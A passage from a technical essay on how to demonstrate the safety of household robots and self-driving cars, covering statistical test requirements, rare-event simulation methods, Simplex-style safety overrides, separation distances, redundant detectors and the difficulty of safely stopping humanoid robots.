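| 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 500 years |

The test in the third row has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. If the cars were only 5% safer than people, it would take 215 billion miles. Testing for more common events takes fewer miles. Showing that the cars cause no more reported injuries than human drivers would take 3.9 million miles without an injury, or two months of driving.

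Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies cannot prove their cars are safe through test driving alone before releasing them. They assumed a fleet of 100 cars, but Waymo had 3,000 by February 2026, which could cover 275 million miles in five months at the same pace per car. As with the household fleet, a company gets that many cars only by using them to serve the public.

The calculation in the second row also applies to household robots. To measure any failure rate to within 20%, testers must observe about 96 failures. At 99.9% task success, the household fleet produces 96 failed tasks in about an hour. At the upper limit of PL d, 96 failures would take more than two and a half years, and by then 96 households would have lost the safety function.

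A lower confidence level makes every test shorter. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for components. At that level, the fleet could pass a test for PL d in a week, but a function with a failure rate exactly at the limit would pass half the time.

### Three thousand tasks in one home

The rule of three assumes independent trials. But trials in one home share the same floor, lamps, furniture and children, so the second thousand tasks there add much less information than the first thousand.

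Suppose the robot fails at 10% of tasks in one home out of 100, perhaps because a certain kind of window interferes with its camera, and never fails anywhere else. Its average success rate is 99.9%. The robot should pass a test of 3,000 tasks only 5% of the time.

| How testers divide 3,000 tasks | Chance of a perfect score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 tasks in one home | 99% |
| 100 tasks in each of 30 homes | 74% |
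| 10 tasks in each of 300 homes | 14% |
| One task in each of 3,000 homes | 5% |

If failures depend on the home, testers should count homes as well as tasks. A test in 30 homes, as many as Figure rented for its test, would usually miss a problem that occurs in one home in 100. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one home in 100 has such a problem, testers need to check 299 homes and find it in none of them.

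Statisticians can correct for dependence between trials by counting fewer of them. Thumm and colleagues did this because each of their prediction windows contained 50 body positions and shared 49 of them with the next. They measured how long failures tended to persist and reduced their sample size accordingly. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, treat the dependence as uncertain. Their model includes the unknown chance that a run fails if the previous one did, and an assessor states how confident they are that failures cluster.

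### Tests that don't match use

Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to use reliability measured in one environment to calculate it for another. Bajracharya's team also saw reliability change with the environment when its robot did much worse in a real grocery store than in the mock one.

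Even a perfectly representative test can include too few hours near the most vulnerable people to prove a low failure rate for them. Suppose a toddler is within reach of the arm during 1% of the fleet's working hours. Three million hours of testing would include only 30,000 with a toddler that close. If no dangerous failure occurs, the test shows a rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour on average, but only below 10⁻⁴ for hours near toddlers. The detector could fail near toddlers 20 times as often as the PL d limit allows and still have a 55% chance of no dangerous failures in those hours. To prove a rate below 10⁻⁶ near toddlers, the fleet would have to run for 300 million hours, which would take more than eight years.

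### Every update restarts the count

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only if they all use the same version of the software. A manufacturer that updates its detector every four weeks would never complete the fleet's 30-day test. If it first released each version to 1,000 homes as a precaution, those homes would need 300 days to complete the test.

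This rule makes sense even though most updates are small and meant to improve the robot. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse that fault could make the system. If engineers are 90% sure that an update made nothing worse, perfect results from the old version can't by themselves justify 95% confidence in the new one. When the update retrains a neural network, it may be hard to justify being even 90% sure that nothing got worse.

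After a dangerous failure, a manufacturer can therefore either leave the robot as it is and complete the longer test, or repair the fault and start again from zero, because the repaired robot has no test record. It has to repair any fault that could injure someone.

Engineers can still use old results to forecast reliability. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019) fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data, during which the software changed repeatedly. They found that the models could help engineers plan tests if the forecasts were checked and corrected as new data arrived. *Safety Case Templates* accepts the forecasts as supporting evidence but still requires some road testing of each version, because a version can be worse than the one before even when the overall trend is improving.

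Testing is also slow when testers repair faults as they find them. Littlewood and Strigini report that after 40 failures of a command and control system, testers had run it for 22 times its estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio had risen to 70. A finished version that does not fail during the test needs to run for only three times the average time to failure it is supposed to prove.

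### How much can earlier evidence save?

The rule of three uses only the test results, although engineers usually know a good deal about a robot from its design, its components and earlier models. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the test results, but an assessor must first use it to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and an optimistic guess can decide the outcome.

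Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to include what engineers knew before road testing while avoiding optimistic bias. In the simplest form of the method, the assessor states only how confident they are that the system meets an engineering goal stricter than the final claim. The calculation then uses the least favourable prior distribution consistent with that confidence.

Take a person detector that must have fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. The engineers aimed for 10⁻⁷, and the assessor is 90% confident that they succeeded. In the least favourable case, a detector that meets the goal only just meets it, so it has the lowest possible chance of surviving the test. A detector that misses the goal is only just above 10⁻⁶, so it has the highest chance of passing undetected. After *t* hours without a dangerous failure, the confidence in the claim is at least

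0.9 · e^(−10⁻⁷*t*) / [0.9 · e^(−10⁻⁷*t*) + 0.1 · e^(−10⁻⁶*t*)]

This reaches 95% after about 830,000 hours, compared with three million under the rule of three. The fleet would need a little over eight days instead of 30. The next table shows how strongly the result depends on the assessor's starting confidence.

| Confidence before the test that the detector meets the goal | Hours needed without a dangerous failure | Fleet time |
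|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million | 33 days |
| 80% | 1.7 million | 17 days |
| 90% | 830,000 | 8 days |
| 95% | None | None |

The method does not shorten the test if the assessor starts with 50% confidence in the claim, and an assessor who starts with 95% already believes it before the test begins. The method is useful between those values, where a difference of ten percentage points in the assessor's judgement can halve the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) also gives the method qualified support, finding that it makes sound arguments feasible for certain combinations of required reliability and prior belief.

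Littlewood and Strigini were sceptical of relying on such beliefs. In their example, a system must have a median time to failure of a million hours, but testers can test it for only 1,000. In the simplest version of their model, each failure-free hour of testing adds one hour to the median. The testers must already believe before the test that the median is 999,000 hours, and the test adds the remaining 0.1%.

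They also calculated how much confidence a good track record justifies. If a company's methods have succeeded in all *n* previous projects, and nothing else is known, the expected chance of success in the next one is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). To reach 90%, the company needs eight earlier detectors that were similar to the new one and were all shown to meet the goal of 10⁻⁷. By the rule of three, showing this takes 30 million hours of testing for each detector.

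For aircraft software, their scepticism is still justified, because cutting 114 years of testing by the same proportion would leave more than 30. For a household robot at PL d, prior evidence could shorten the test from a month of fleet operation to about a week, which is equivalent to cutting a single robot's work from 820 years to about 230. A manufacturer with ten prototypes and no customers would still need almost 23 years to complete the shorter test, running each robot ten hours a day.

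## Can simulation and targeted tests shorten the proof?

In a simulator, engineers can test situations that would be too dangerous in a home, and they can run thousands of copies of the robot at once. Suppose each robot in a fleet of 10,000 carries one hot pan a day past a child, and burns the child on one trip in a million. The fleet would then burn a child about every 100 days. Nobody could justify measuring this rate by waiting for burns in real homes. Engineers can measure it in a simulator without hurting anyone, but if the simulator copies ordinary life, burns will be just as rare per trip.

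### Waiting for one in a million

The simplest method, called Monte Carlo simulation, is to simulate *N* ordinary trips and count the burns. If the true rate is *p*, the expected count is *pN*, and chance typically shifts it by about √(*pN*). The relative error of the estimated rate is therefore

√(*pN*) / (*pN*) = 1 / √(*pN*)

For a relative error of 10%, *pN* must be 100. At one burn per million trips, that takes 100 million simulated trips. But 10% is only the typical error, and the actual error would be larger about a third of the time. To be within 10% with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 384 million trips.

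If a trip lasts one minute and the simulator runs in real time, 100 million trips take 190 years on one copy of the simulator, or 46 days on 1,500 copies. Every update to the controller would restart the count. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder version of this problem with a simulated four-legged robot. The robot failed in about 3.6 of 10,000 runs, so seeing 100 failures would have taken about 280,000 ordinary runs.

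Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that rarity makes failures hard to learn from as well as hard to count. They say critical events have rarity *r* when they make up 10⁻ʳ of the data. Under their assumptions, a training signal calculated from all the data then has at least 10ʳ times the variance of one calculated from the critical events alone. Each further nine of reliability adds one to *r*, which would make the signal's variance ten times as large. Liu and Feng say this problem arises even without a long tail of failures, because a single kind of failure can be too rare to learn from.

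### Making the danger common

Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions much more frequent in the simulator than in life, and then corrects the result. Suppose a child runs across the robot's path on one trip in 10,000, and the robot then burns the child one time in 100. Engineers could measure the burn rate like this:

1. They make the child run in half of the simulated trips.
2. They give each trip a weight, which is the probability of its conditions in real life divided by their probability in the simulator. A trip with a running child has a weight of 1/10,000 divided by 1/2, or 1/5,000.
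3. They add up the weights of all trips that end in a burn, and divide by the number of trips.

In 20,000 trips, the child runs 10,000 times and the robot burns the child about 100 times. The estimated burn rate is 100 × 1/5,000 ÷ 20,000, or one in a million per trip, which is as precise as the estimate from 100 million ordinary trips.

In general, the estimated failure rate is

(1/*N*) Σ *F*(*xᵢ*) · *P*(*xᵢ*) / *q*(*xᵢ*)

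where *xᵢ* stands for the conditions of trip *i*, *P* is their probability in real life and *q* their probability in the simulator. *F* is 1 if the trip ends in a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average as long as *q* is above zero wherever the robot can fail.

A single estimate can still be badly wrong. Suppose the robot also burns a child who sits still, on one in a million of the other trips. The true rate is then two in a million, but the 10,000 simulated trips without a running child have only a 1% chance of including such a burn. Engineers would nearly always report half the true rate and see no sign of the error in their data. If such a burn did occur in the simulation, its weight of about 2 would raise the estimate to roughly 100 in a million.

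Importance sampling therefore works well only if engineers have a good idea of where the failures are. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) limits the damage from a bad guess by mixing ordinary conditions into the sample. If a tenth of the sample follows real-life probabilities, for example, no weight can exceed 10.

Long scenes are also difficult because a child makes many movements during one trip, and every movement whose probability engineers change multiplies the weight by another ratio. If they double or halve the probability of each of 20 movements, the weights could range from about a millionth to about a million, and a handful of runs would then determine the result.

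### Traffic that cuts in at the worst moment

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, avoided most of these huge weights by altering their simulated traffic only at selected moments. At those moments, one nearby car could make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in, with a probability set by a neural network. Otherwise, the traffic copied recorded human driving.

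To train this network, they estimated the crash risk at each moment and discarded the noncritical moments. In the basic highway experiment, this removed 99.78% of the time steps. The network's reward depended on the variance of the final estimate, so it learned to make the test more precise instead of causing as many crashes as possible.

The table shows how many runs they needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, which takes about 30 crashes in ordinary simulation.

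| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

In the last two tests, a real car drove on a closed track and reacted to simulated cars around it. Those two comparisons are based on a calculation, because nobody drove the car through ordinary traffic 25 million times.

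For the two-lane highway, Feng and colleagues also ran the slow test, with 234 million runs in ordinary traffic. The trained traffic caused crashes about 20,000 times as often as ordinary traffic, but after weighting, the rate, types and severity of crashes matched the slow test within the margin of error. The same trained traffic also gave an accurate estimate for a second driving program, about 1,000 times faster than ordinary traffic. Reusing it this way would help a manufacturer that has to test every update.

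Feng and colleagues varied only the roads and the other vehicles. They left out weather, for example, and suggest adding it using more recorded data. To copy the method, a robot manufacturer would first need recordings of how children and adults move around kitchens.

### Six stages of one in ten

To use splitting, engineers need a measure of how close each run has come to a failure, but they don't need to know which conditions cause one. For cars, *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) measures safety by the shortest time to a collision during a run. For the hot pan, engineers could use the distance between the pan and the child.

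Suppose the first five stages are distances, from two metres down to ten centimetres, and the sixth is contact. One trip in ten reaches the first stage, and one in ten of the trips that reach any stage goes on to the next.

1. Engineers simulate 5,400 trips. About 540 reach the first distance, and the simulator saves the complete state of each at that moment.
2. They start 5,400 new runs from the saved states, with different random movements by the child. About 540 reach the second distance.
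3. They repeat this until some runs end in contact.
4. They multiply the six shares, which gives 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

This takes 32,400 runs, most of them only part of a trip. Each stage contributes a relative variance of 0.9 / (0.1 × 5,400), or about 0.0017. The six variances add up to 0.01, which gives a relative error of 10%. The real error would be somewhat larger, because runs that start from the same saved state tend to have similar outcomes.

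Splitting saves little when a failure comes without warning. If the gripper suddenly loses its hold and splashes a child two metres away, the run never passes through the intermediate distances. Engineers could add grip force to their measure, but only if they thought of that failure beforehand.

### Searching for the likeliest accident

Adaptive stress testing looks for failures without measuring how often they happen. A search program controls the robot's surroundings and learns by trial and error how to make the robot fail. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a loop that would work like this for the hot pan:

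1. The search program chooses the next event, such as a step by the child or an error in the camera's distance reading.
2. The simulator carries out the event and lets the robot react.
3. The simulator returns the probability of the event, and whether the robot has burned the child.
4. The search program turns these into a reward and adjusts its choices.

According to *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), the standard reward favours likely events and, when a run ends without a failure, subtracts a penalty based on the distance of the miss. The program is therefore rewarded for bringing the pan closer to the child through ordinary movements. Without the preference for likely events, it might report unrealistic failures, such as the robot hitting a child who runs at 60 km/h.

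*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. The search found several types of near collision, which the researchers reported to the system's developers. The results contributed to the case for certifying ACAS X. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars. It showed that deep reinforcement learning was more efficient than an older search method and found failures that were more likely to occur.

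Adaptive stress testing can quickly disprove a claim that a robot is safe, but it can't prove one. It searches for the most likely path to an accident, and the accident rate also depends on how many other paths there are. Suppose the most likely path to a burn has a probability of one in ten billion per trip. With ten equally likely paths, the robot burns a child on one trip in a billion, but with 10,000 it does so on one in a million. The search may also find no failures because it covered the wrong scenarios.

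### Targeted tests of robots

He and colleagues trained a small network to score the risk of each situation, and used the scores to choose where to test and what to train on. For the four-legged robot, the situations were bumps and hollows of different sizes. The original controller failed at least 681 times in about 120,000 targeted runs, compared with about 43 expected failures in the same number of ordinary runs. Extra training on risky ground and a rule for switching between the old and new controllers cut the weighted failure rate from 3.58 to 1.47 in 10,000, a gain of about 0.4 nines.

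They also tested a real robot arm that put a banana on a plate, in 50 trials weighted by the same method. The estimated failure rate fell from 11.2% (95% range 6.2 to 16.7%) to 3.7% (1.3 to 6.6%), but the ranges overlap slightly. A few trials had much larger weights than the rest, so the effective sample size (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares) was only about 12. Targeting risky situations does not guarantee a precise estimate, and He and colleagues advise checking the actual weights.

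### Simulators learned from video

Engineers need a lot of time to build a realistic kitchen in an ordinary simulator. An alternative is a learned world model, a neural network that predicts what the robot's camera will see after each movement. The controller chooses a movement from the predicted picture, the world model predicts the next picture, and the cycle repeats. A person or another AI model then judges from the resulting video whether the robot succeeded.

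World models are already good at ranking controllers. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 between its scores for eight controllers and those on RoboArena, a leaderboard based on tests with real robots. The whole evaluation took 100 hours of processor time. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six controllers, and *PlayWorld* (2026), which looked closely at how robots touch and push objects, reports 0.88.

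The success rates themselves are less accurate. Both world models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks look easier than they were for real robots. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found a slight bias in the same direction, but reasonably argues that such a simulator can still pick out promising controllers. One cause is that world models sometimes show a robot completing a task after it has missed its grip, as *DreamTrue* (2026) found in existing models. Further training on this problem cut the average error in the success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

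*PrimeSim* (2026) reports an average error of 2.8 percentage points in estimating the success rates of eight controllers, which ranged from 29% to 85%. Another world model underestimated the success rates of the three best controllers by 12 to 18 points. But *PrimeSim* and *DreamTrue* both measured error against conventional simulators, so their errors don't include the difference between those simulators and reality.

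An error of 2.8 points hardly matters when a company is choosing between controllers with 60% and 80% success. But a robot with 99.9% success fails at only 0.1% of tasks, so the error is 28 times its failure rate. A world model could wrongly predict success for half of those failures and still estimate the success rate to within 0.05 points. To support a claim of 99.9% success, engineers need to know how often a simulator misses failures, and they can't learn that from a high correlation between simulated and real success rates among mediocre controllers.

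### Correcting many simulations with a few real trials

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use real trials to measure and remove a simulator's bias. They run *n* situations both on the real robot and in the simulator, and another *N* in the simulator only. One version of their estimate is

(1/*N*) Σ *fⱼ* + (1/*n*) Σ (*Yᵢ* − *fᵢ*)

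Here *f* is a simulated score and *Y* is the real score in the same situation. The first term is the average score in the extra simulations. The second is the average difference between the real and simulated scores in the paired trials.

Suppose the household robot carries a pan successfully in 95% of 2,000 simulations. In 50 other trials, each run both in the simulator and in reality, it succeeds 47 times in the simulator (94%) but only 45 times in reality (90%). The simulator overstated the success rate by four points in these trials, so subtracting four points from 95% gives a corrected estimate of 91%.

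More simulations reduce the uncertainty only in the first term. The uncertainty in the second depends on the number of real trials and on how much *Y* − *f* varies between situations. Even unlimited simulations therefore help only if *Y* − *f* varies less than the real scores do. If real and simulated scores vary equally, this requires a correlation above 0.5 between them.

The team tested two controllers on a real robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, using 60 paired trials for each estimate. For each real trial, they averaged 20 simulated runs with slightly different starting positions to make the simulated scores steadier.

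| Controller and test | Correlation with reality | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to put a tomato on a plate | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General controller, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General controller, three easier positions | −0.05 | None |

In the last row, the general controller succeeded more often from the three easier positions, and the simulator could no longer predict the small remaining differences. This is a concern for anyone who wants to prove high reliability.

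It is doubtful that a 25% reduction in real trials would carry over to a test of 99.9% reliability, where it would lower the number needed from 2,995 to about 2,250. A robot that reliable has a 94% chance of completing 60 paired trials without a failure, which would leave engineers with no real failures to compare with the simulated ones.

### What more runs can't fix

Contact is hard to simulate. *PlayWorld* points out that small errors in the timing or force of a contact, or in the object's exact position, can change the outcome. Badithela and colleagues list friction among the common differences between simulators and reality. If the simulated pan handle is less slippery than a real greasy one, the robot may never drop the pan in the simulator.

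Cloth and liquids are even harder to simulate because they have no fixed shape. A towel can crumple in countless ways, and the weight of hot oil shifts as the robot turns. Engineers can repeat a simulated test with many values for friction or stiffness, but the result depends on the range they choose.

Simulations also rely on assumptions about how people behave. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, note that recordings of real traffic often contain only typical behaviour, so they modelled drivers who make imperfect decisions. Such a model may be wrong, and Liu and Feng warn that errors in simulated behaviour can make a vehicle look safer or more dangerous than it is.

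In the hot pan example, the estimated burn rate is proportional to the assumed chance that a child runs across the robot's path. If the simulator assumes this happens on one trip in 10,000 but it actually happens on one in 1,000, the robot will burn ten times as many children as predicted, and running more simulated trips would not reveal the mistake.

But manufacturers can measure this chance in real homes while the robots carry cold dishes. If each robot made one trip a day, the fleet would encounter 96 running children in 96 days, enough to measure the chance to within about 20%. Waiting for 96 burns would take 26 years. Simulation can shorten the proof most when engineers measure the common conditions in real life and simulate only the robot's rare failures under those conditions.

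No sampling method can reveal a failure mode that nobody put into the simulator. If no simulated pan has a loose handle, the robot will never drop one for that reason, even in 100 billion simulated trips. Importance sampling can make a rare event common, but it can't produce an event whose simulated probability is zero.

Real trips include causes of failure that nobody has thought of, but it takes many trips to prove that failures are rare. By the rule of three, 30,000 real trips without a burn show only that the burn rate is below one in 10,000. To claim a rate of one in a million from simulation, a manufacturer must also argue that it has modelled every important cause. That is hard to believe, because failures in homes have many rare causes.

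When a real robot fails for a new reason, such as dropping a pan because its handle was loose, engineers can add that cause to the simulated tests of every later version. If importance sampling needs 20,000 one-minute trips to test for it, 1,500 copies of the simulator can finish them in about 13 minutes.

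## Can a robot be safe even if its learned controller is not near-perfect?

A robot can be much safer than its learned controller if a simpler part can overrule the controller in time. The manufacturer then needs strong proof only for the simpler part. Reaching the PL d limit by repairing the controller alone could take about 610,000 repairs, because engineers would have to find the many reasons the arm might hit someone. A safety function that stops the arm near people works without engineers having to find those reasons.

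Stopping a robot keeps people safe only if the stop prevents the harm and does not cause another one. An arm on a heavy wheeled base usually meets both conditions when the danger is a collision. A walking humanoid may fall over when it stops, and stopping cannot undo a wrong dose of medicine that a robot has already given.

### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

Engineers call the usual arrangement Simplex. It dates from about 1997, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts:

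- A high-performance controller does the work. It can be a neural network, and nobody has to prove that it is safe.
- A high-assurance controller keeps the machine stable and safe, even if it works slowly or not at all in the meantime.
- A decision module monitors the machine and the movements that the high-performance controller proposes. It switches to the high-assurance controller if a movement could lead to danger, and switches back once the machine is safe and stable.

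The high-assurance controller can be very simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up. For a household robot's arm, the backup could be a brake.

The decision module has to switch while the backup can still prevent the harm. An arm that moves at one metre per second and slows evenly to a stop over 0.3 seconds travels another 15 cm, so braking when it is 10 cm from someone's face would be too late. But if the module always switches very early, the learned controller has little freedom to act. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) describes a mobile robot with several backup controllers and a way to calculate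 the region in which those controllers could keep it safe under the current conditions. This gives the learned controller more freedom than a single region calculated for all conditions. The robot stayed safe when the team introduced faults.

Even the backup controller can be a neural network if software checks its plans while the machine runs. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that such checks can replace a proof that the backup controller is safe. In one case study, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks avoided collisions even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

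### Distance, weight and softness

Speed and separation monitoring applies the same idea to collisions, by slowing or stopping the robot as a person approaches. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, calculate the necessary distance with a formula from ISO 13855, a standard on where to place protective sensors:

*S* = *K* · *T* + *C*

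Here *K* is the person's approach speed, which the standard sets at 1,600 mm per second for walking. *T* is the time from detection to standstill, and *C* allows for how far a hand can reach in before the sensor detects it. If *C* is left out, an arm that stops within 0.3 seconds needs 48 cm of separation, which is practical in most kitchens. A robot that takes 1.1 seconds needs 1.76 metres. If the robot is moving towards the person, its speed adds to theirs.

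Force limiting lets the robot work closer to people. How hard an arm hits depends partly on its energy of motion, which is half its mass times the square of its speed. A 4 kg forearm has 2 joules at 1 metre per second and 0.125 joules at 0.25 metres per second. Halving the weight halves the energy at the same speed, and padding spreads the force over a larger area. Engineers can also put a spring between the motor and the joint, so the arm gives way before the motor's full inertia pushes against the person.

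Light limbs and padding keep working when the sensors, software and power fail, unlike a force limit in software. But a light arm can't lift a full laundry basket, and anything it carries adds to the energy of a collision. A soft arm also doesn't protect people from a knife it is holding.

### How much does a second safety layer add?

The detector in the earlier example misses one person in 1,000, or 100 people a day across the fleet's 100,000 daily encounters. If the manufacturer adds a second detector that is equally good and fails independently, both will miss the same person only once in a million encounters, or once every ten days across the fleet. Two ordinary detectors would then match the rate of hardware faults at the upper limit of PL d.

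But some causes make both detectors fail together. If each detector fails with probability *p*, and a share *β* of its failures have a common cause, the chance that both fail is approximately

*βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]²

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both detectors miss a person | Missed people in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| None | Once in 1,000,000 encounters | 1 every ten days |
| 1% | Once in 91,000 | 1 a day |
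| 10% | Once in 9,900 | 10 a day |
| 50% | Once in 2,000 | 50 a day |

If the two detectors share a tenth of their failures, adding the second reduces misses only tenfold instead of a thousandfold. Making both detectors ten times more reliable would then reduce the number of people missed from ten a day to one. Reducing the share of common failures from 10% to 1% would help almost as much and may be cheaper.

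*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that redundant computing remains vulnerable to design faults, which are common in learned components. For example, two copies of the same camera network would both miss a child in a dark jumper in front of a dark sofa. The paper recommends using different algorithms or sensors. If two different networks use the same camera, a greasy lens would still affect both. A pressure-sensitive skin on the arm would usually fail for different reasons than a camera, but it detects people only when they touch it.

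Manufacturers rarely know how many failures have a common cause. ISO 13849-1 uses a checklist that awards points for protective measures, and a redundant design needs at least 65. Ding and colleagues also make the cautious assumption that 10% of failures in the conventional electronics they study have a common cause. Nobody has shown that 10% is cautious for two neural networks trained on similar pictures of homes.

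### Predicting where a person could move

A robot that stops whenever someone might conceivably reach it wastes a lot of time. Thumm and colleagues, whose bound on dangerous failures came out just below the PL d limit, wanted to let it keep working closer to people. Earlier methods assume that a person can move in any direction at two metres per second. Their system predicts the person's movement from camera images and surrounds each prediction with a region built to contain the person with a chosen probability. The statistical method for this is called conformal prediction:

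1. A neural network uses two seconds of movement to predict the positions of 13 body joints over the next 0.4 seconds. It also estimates its uncertainty about each position.
2. On recordings that the network did not train on, the team measured the prediction errors and divided each error by the network's estimate of its uncertainty.
3. For each joint and moment, they chose a value that 99.99% of these ratios did not exceed.
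4. During use, the system multiplies that value by the network's current uncertainty. The result is the radius of a sphere around the predicted position.

For example, if the value is 5 and the network's uncertainty is 2 cm, the sphere has a radius of 10 cm. The 99.99% figure holds only if new movements resemble those in the second step. The team used one actor's recordings for that step and another actor's for the test. In the test, joints left their spheres 1.6 times in 10,000 instead of the expected once. Each prediction has 130 spheres (13 joints at ten moments) and fails if a joint leaves any of them. By that measure, 1.3% of predictions failed.

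A program called SARA shield uses these regions to override the robot. Every 4 milliseconds, it takes the next short piece of the planned path and adds a complete stop. If the robot would stay clear of the person's region until it stopped, the shield lets it carry out that piece. Otherwise the robot stays on the last path that passed the check, which also ends in a stop. The robot starts at a standstill, so it always has a verified stop available.

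While the shield shows a clear path, the arm can hit someone only if the prediction has failed, because otherwise the person is inside a region that the arm avoids. The team could therefore calculate its PFHd bound of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ by multiplying the number of checks per hour by the chance that a prediction fails and the chance that a failure leads to contact. The bound is deliberately cautious because the count of four simulated contacts could be low by chance. Taken at face value, that count would give a PFHd of only about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷.

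Larger regions make the robot safer but leave it less space to work in. The table compares four ways of drawing them.

| Method | Median volume of the region | Upper bound on PFHd |
|---|---|---|
| Person may move at 2 m/s in any direction | 686 litres | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Prediction, one cautious value for all joints and moments | 413 litres | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Prediction, separate value for each joint and moment | 90 litres | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
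| Prediction without steps 2 and 3 | 11 litres | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

Calibrating the network's uncertainty made the typical region about eight times larger and cut the bound roughly 17,000-fold. The largest regions from the method in the second row are about twice the size of those in the first row, so that method would sometimes stop the robot unnecessarily, even though it looks best at first.

The bound also depends on how people behave around the robot. In the simulation, the person was in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes per hour. If contacts rose in proportion to that time, 2.5 minutes per hour would put the bound over the PL d limit. Thirty minutes, which is plausible when someone cooks beside the robot, would raise it to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, in the range of PL a. The test data also excluded movements faster than two metres per second, although a person who trips or snatches at something may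 well move that fast.

When an image differs too much from the training data, the system reuses its earlier prediction instead of stopping at once. This reduced unusable input by 24%, but the 99.99% figure was not calibrated for reused predictions.

Thumm and colleagues call their result necessary but not sufficient for PL d. Besides redundant hardware, their system would need automatic fault detection, protection against common-cause failures and measures against software errors. Their calculation covers wrong predictions but not programming errors or computer freezes.

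### A robot that can't safely lose power

The shield depends on the assumption that a stopped robot is safe. Ding and colleagues at Siemens tested that assumption with a Unitree G1, a small humanoid that carried a one-inch cube between two stations. A light curtain monitored the open side of its 3 by 1.5 metre work area. When someone crossed the curtain or pressed the emergency button, a safety computer sent the robot a wireless command to stop.

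The team compared this arrangement with a Siemens emergency stop for ordinary machines.

| Part of the safety chain | Ordinary machine | PFHd | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency button | 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ | Engineers can grade it in the same way |
| Evaluation | Safety computer | 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ | Engineers can grade it in the same way |
| Reaction | Two switches cut the power | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | Robot balances to a standstill, no PFHd known |

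The ordinary machine's failure rates add up to about 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is good enough for PL e. The humanoid's total can't be calculated because the failure rate for one part of its chain is missing. The reliability of a power cutoff would be easy to grade, but a walking robot would fall without power. To stand still, it needs its motors, sensors and balancing software to keep working. Its onboard computer also wasn't designed for safety functions.

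A humanoid is hardest to stop in the middle of a step. When it is on one leg, it usually has to put the other foot down before it can stand still, and stopping too abruptly can make it fall. Ding and colleagues measured 0.3 to 1.0 seconds for the physical stop alone and put the worst-case total, including detection and communication, at about 1.1 seconds. That total assumes a wireless delay of 39 milliseconds, but their settings allow up to 192 milliseconds before the robot must stop by itself. With the longer delay, the total is almost 1.3 seconds and the distance is about two metres, which is more than the width of the work area.

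The team interrupted the wireless connection in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a stable standstill every time. But 12 successes in 12 trials establish with 95% confidence only that the success rate is at least 78%, which is much too low for any performance level.

### The energy of a fall

Brooks explains in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that a falling humanoid is more dangerous than its weight alone suggests. Most humanoids have stiff bodies and correct their balance with powerful motors, which put extra energy into their legs. The legs release that energy against the floor within a few hundred milliseconds if the correction works, but if the robot falls anyway, they may swing freely and hit someone nearby.

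People who feel safe beside a half-sized humanoid may underestimate a full-sized one. Doubling every length multiplies the mass by eight, and Brooks estimates that the energy grows at least as much. The energy released in a fall becomes 16 times as great, because eight times the mass falls from twice the height. A 70 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 80 cm releases about 550 joules, compared with 2 joules for the moving forearm in the earlier example.

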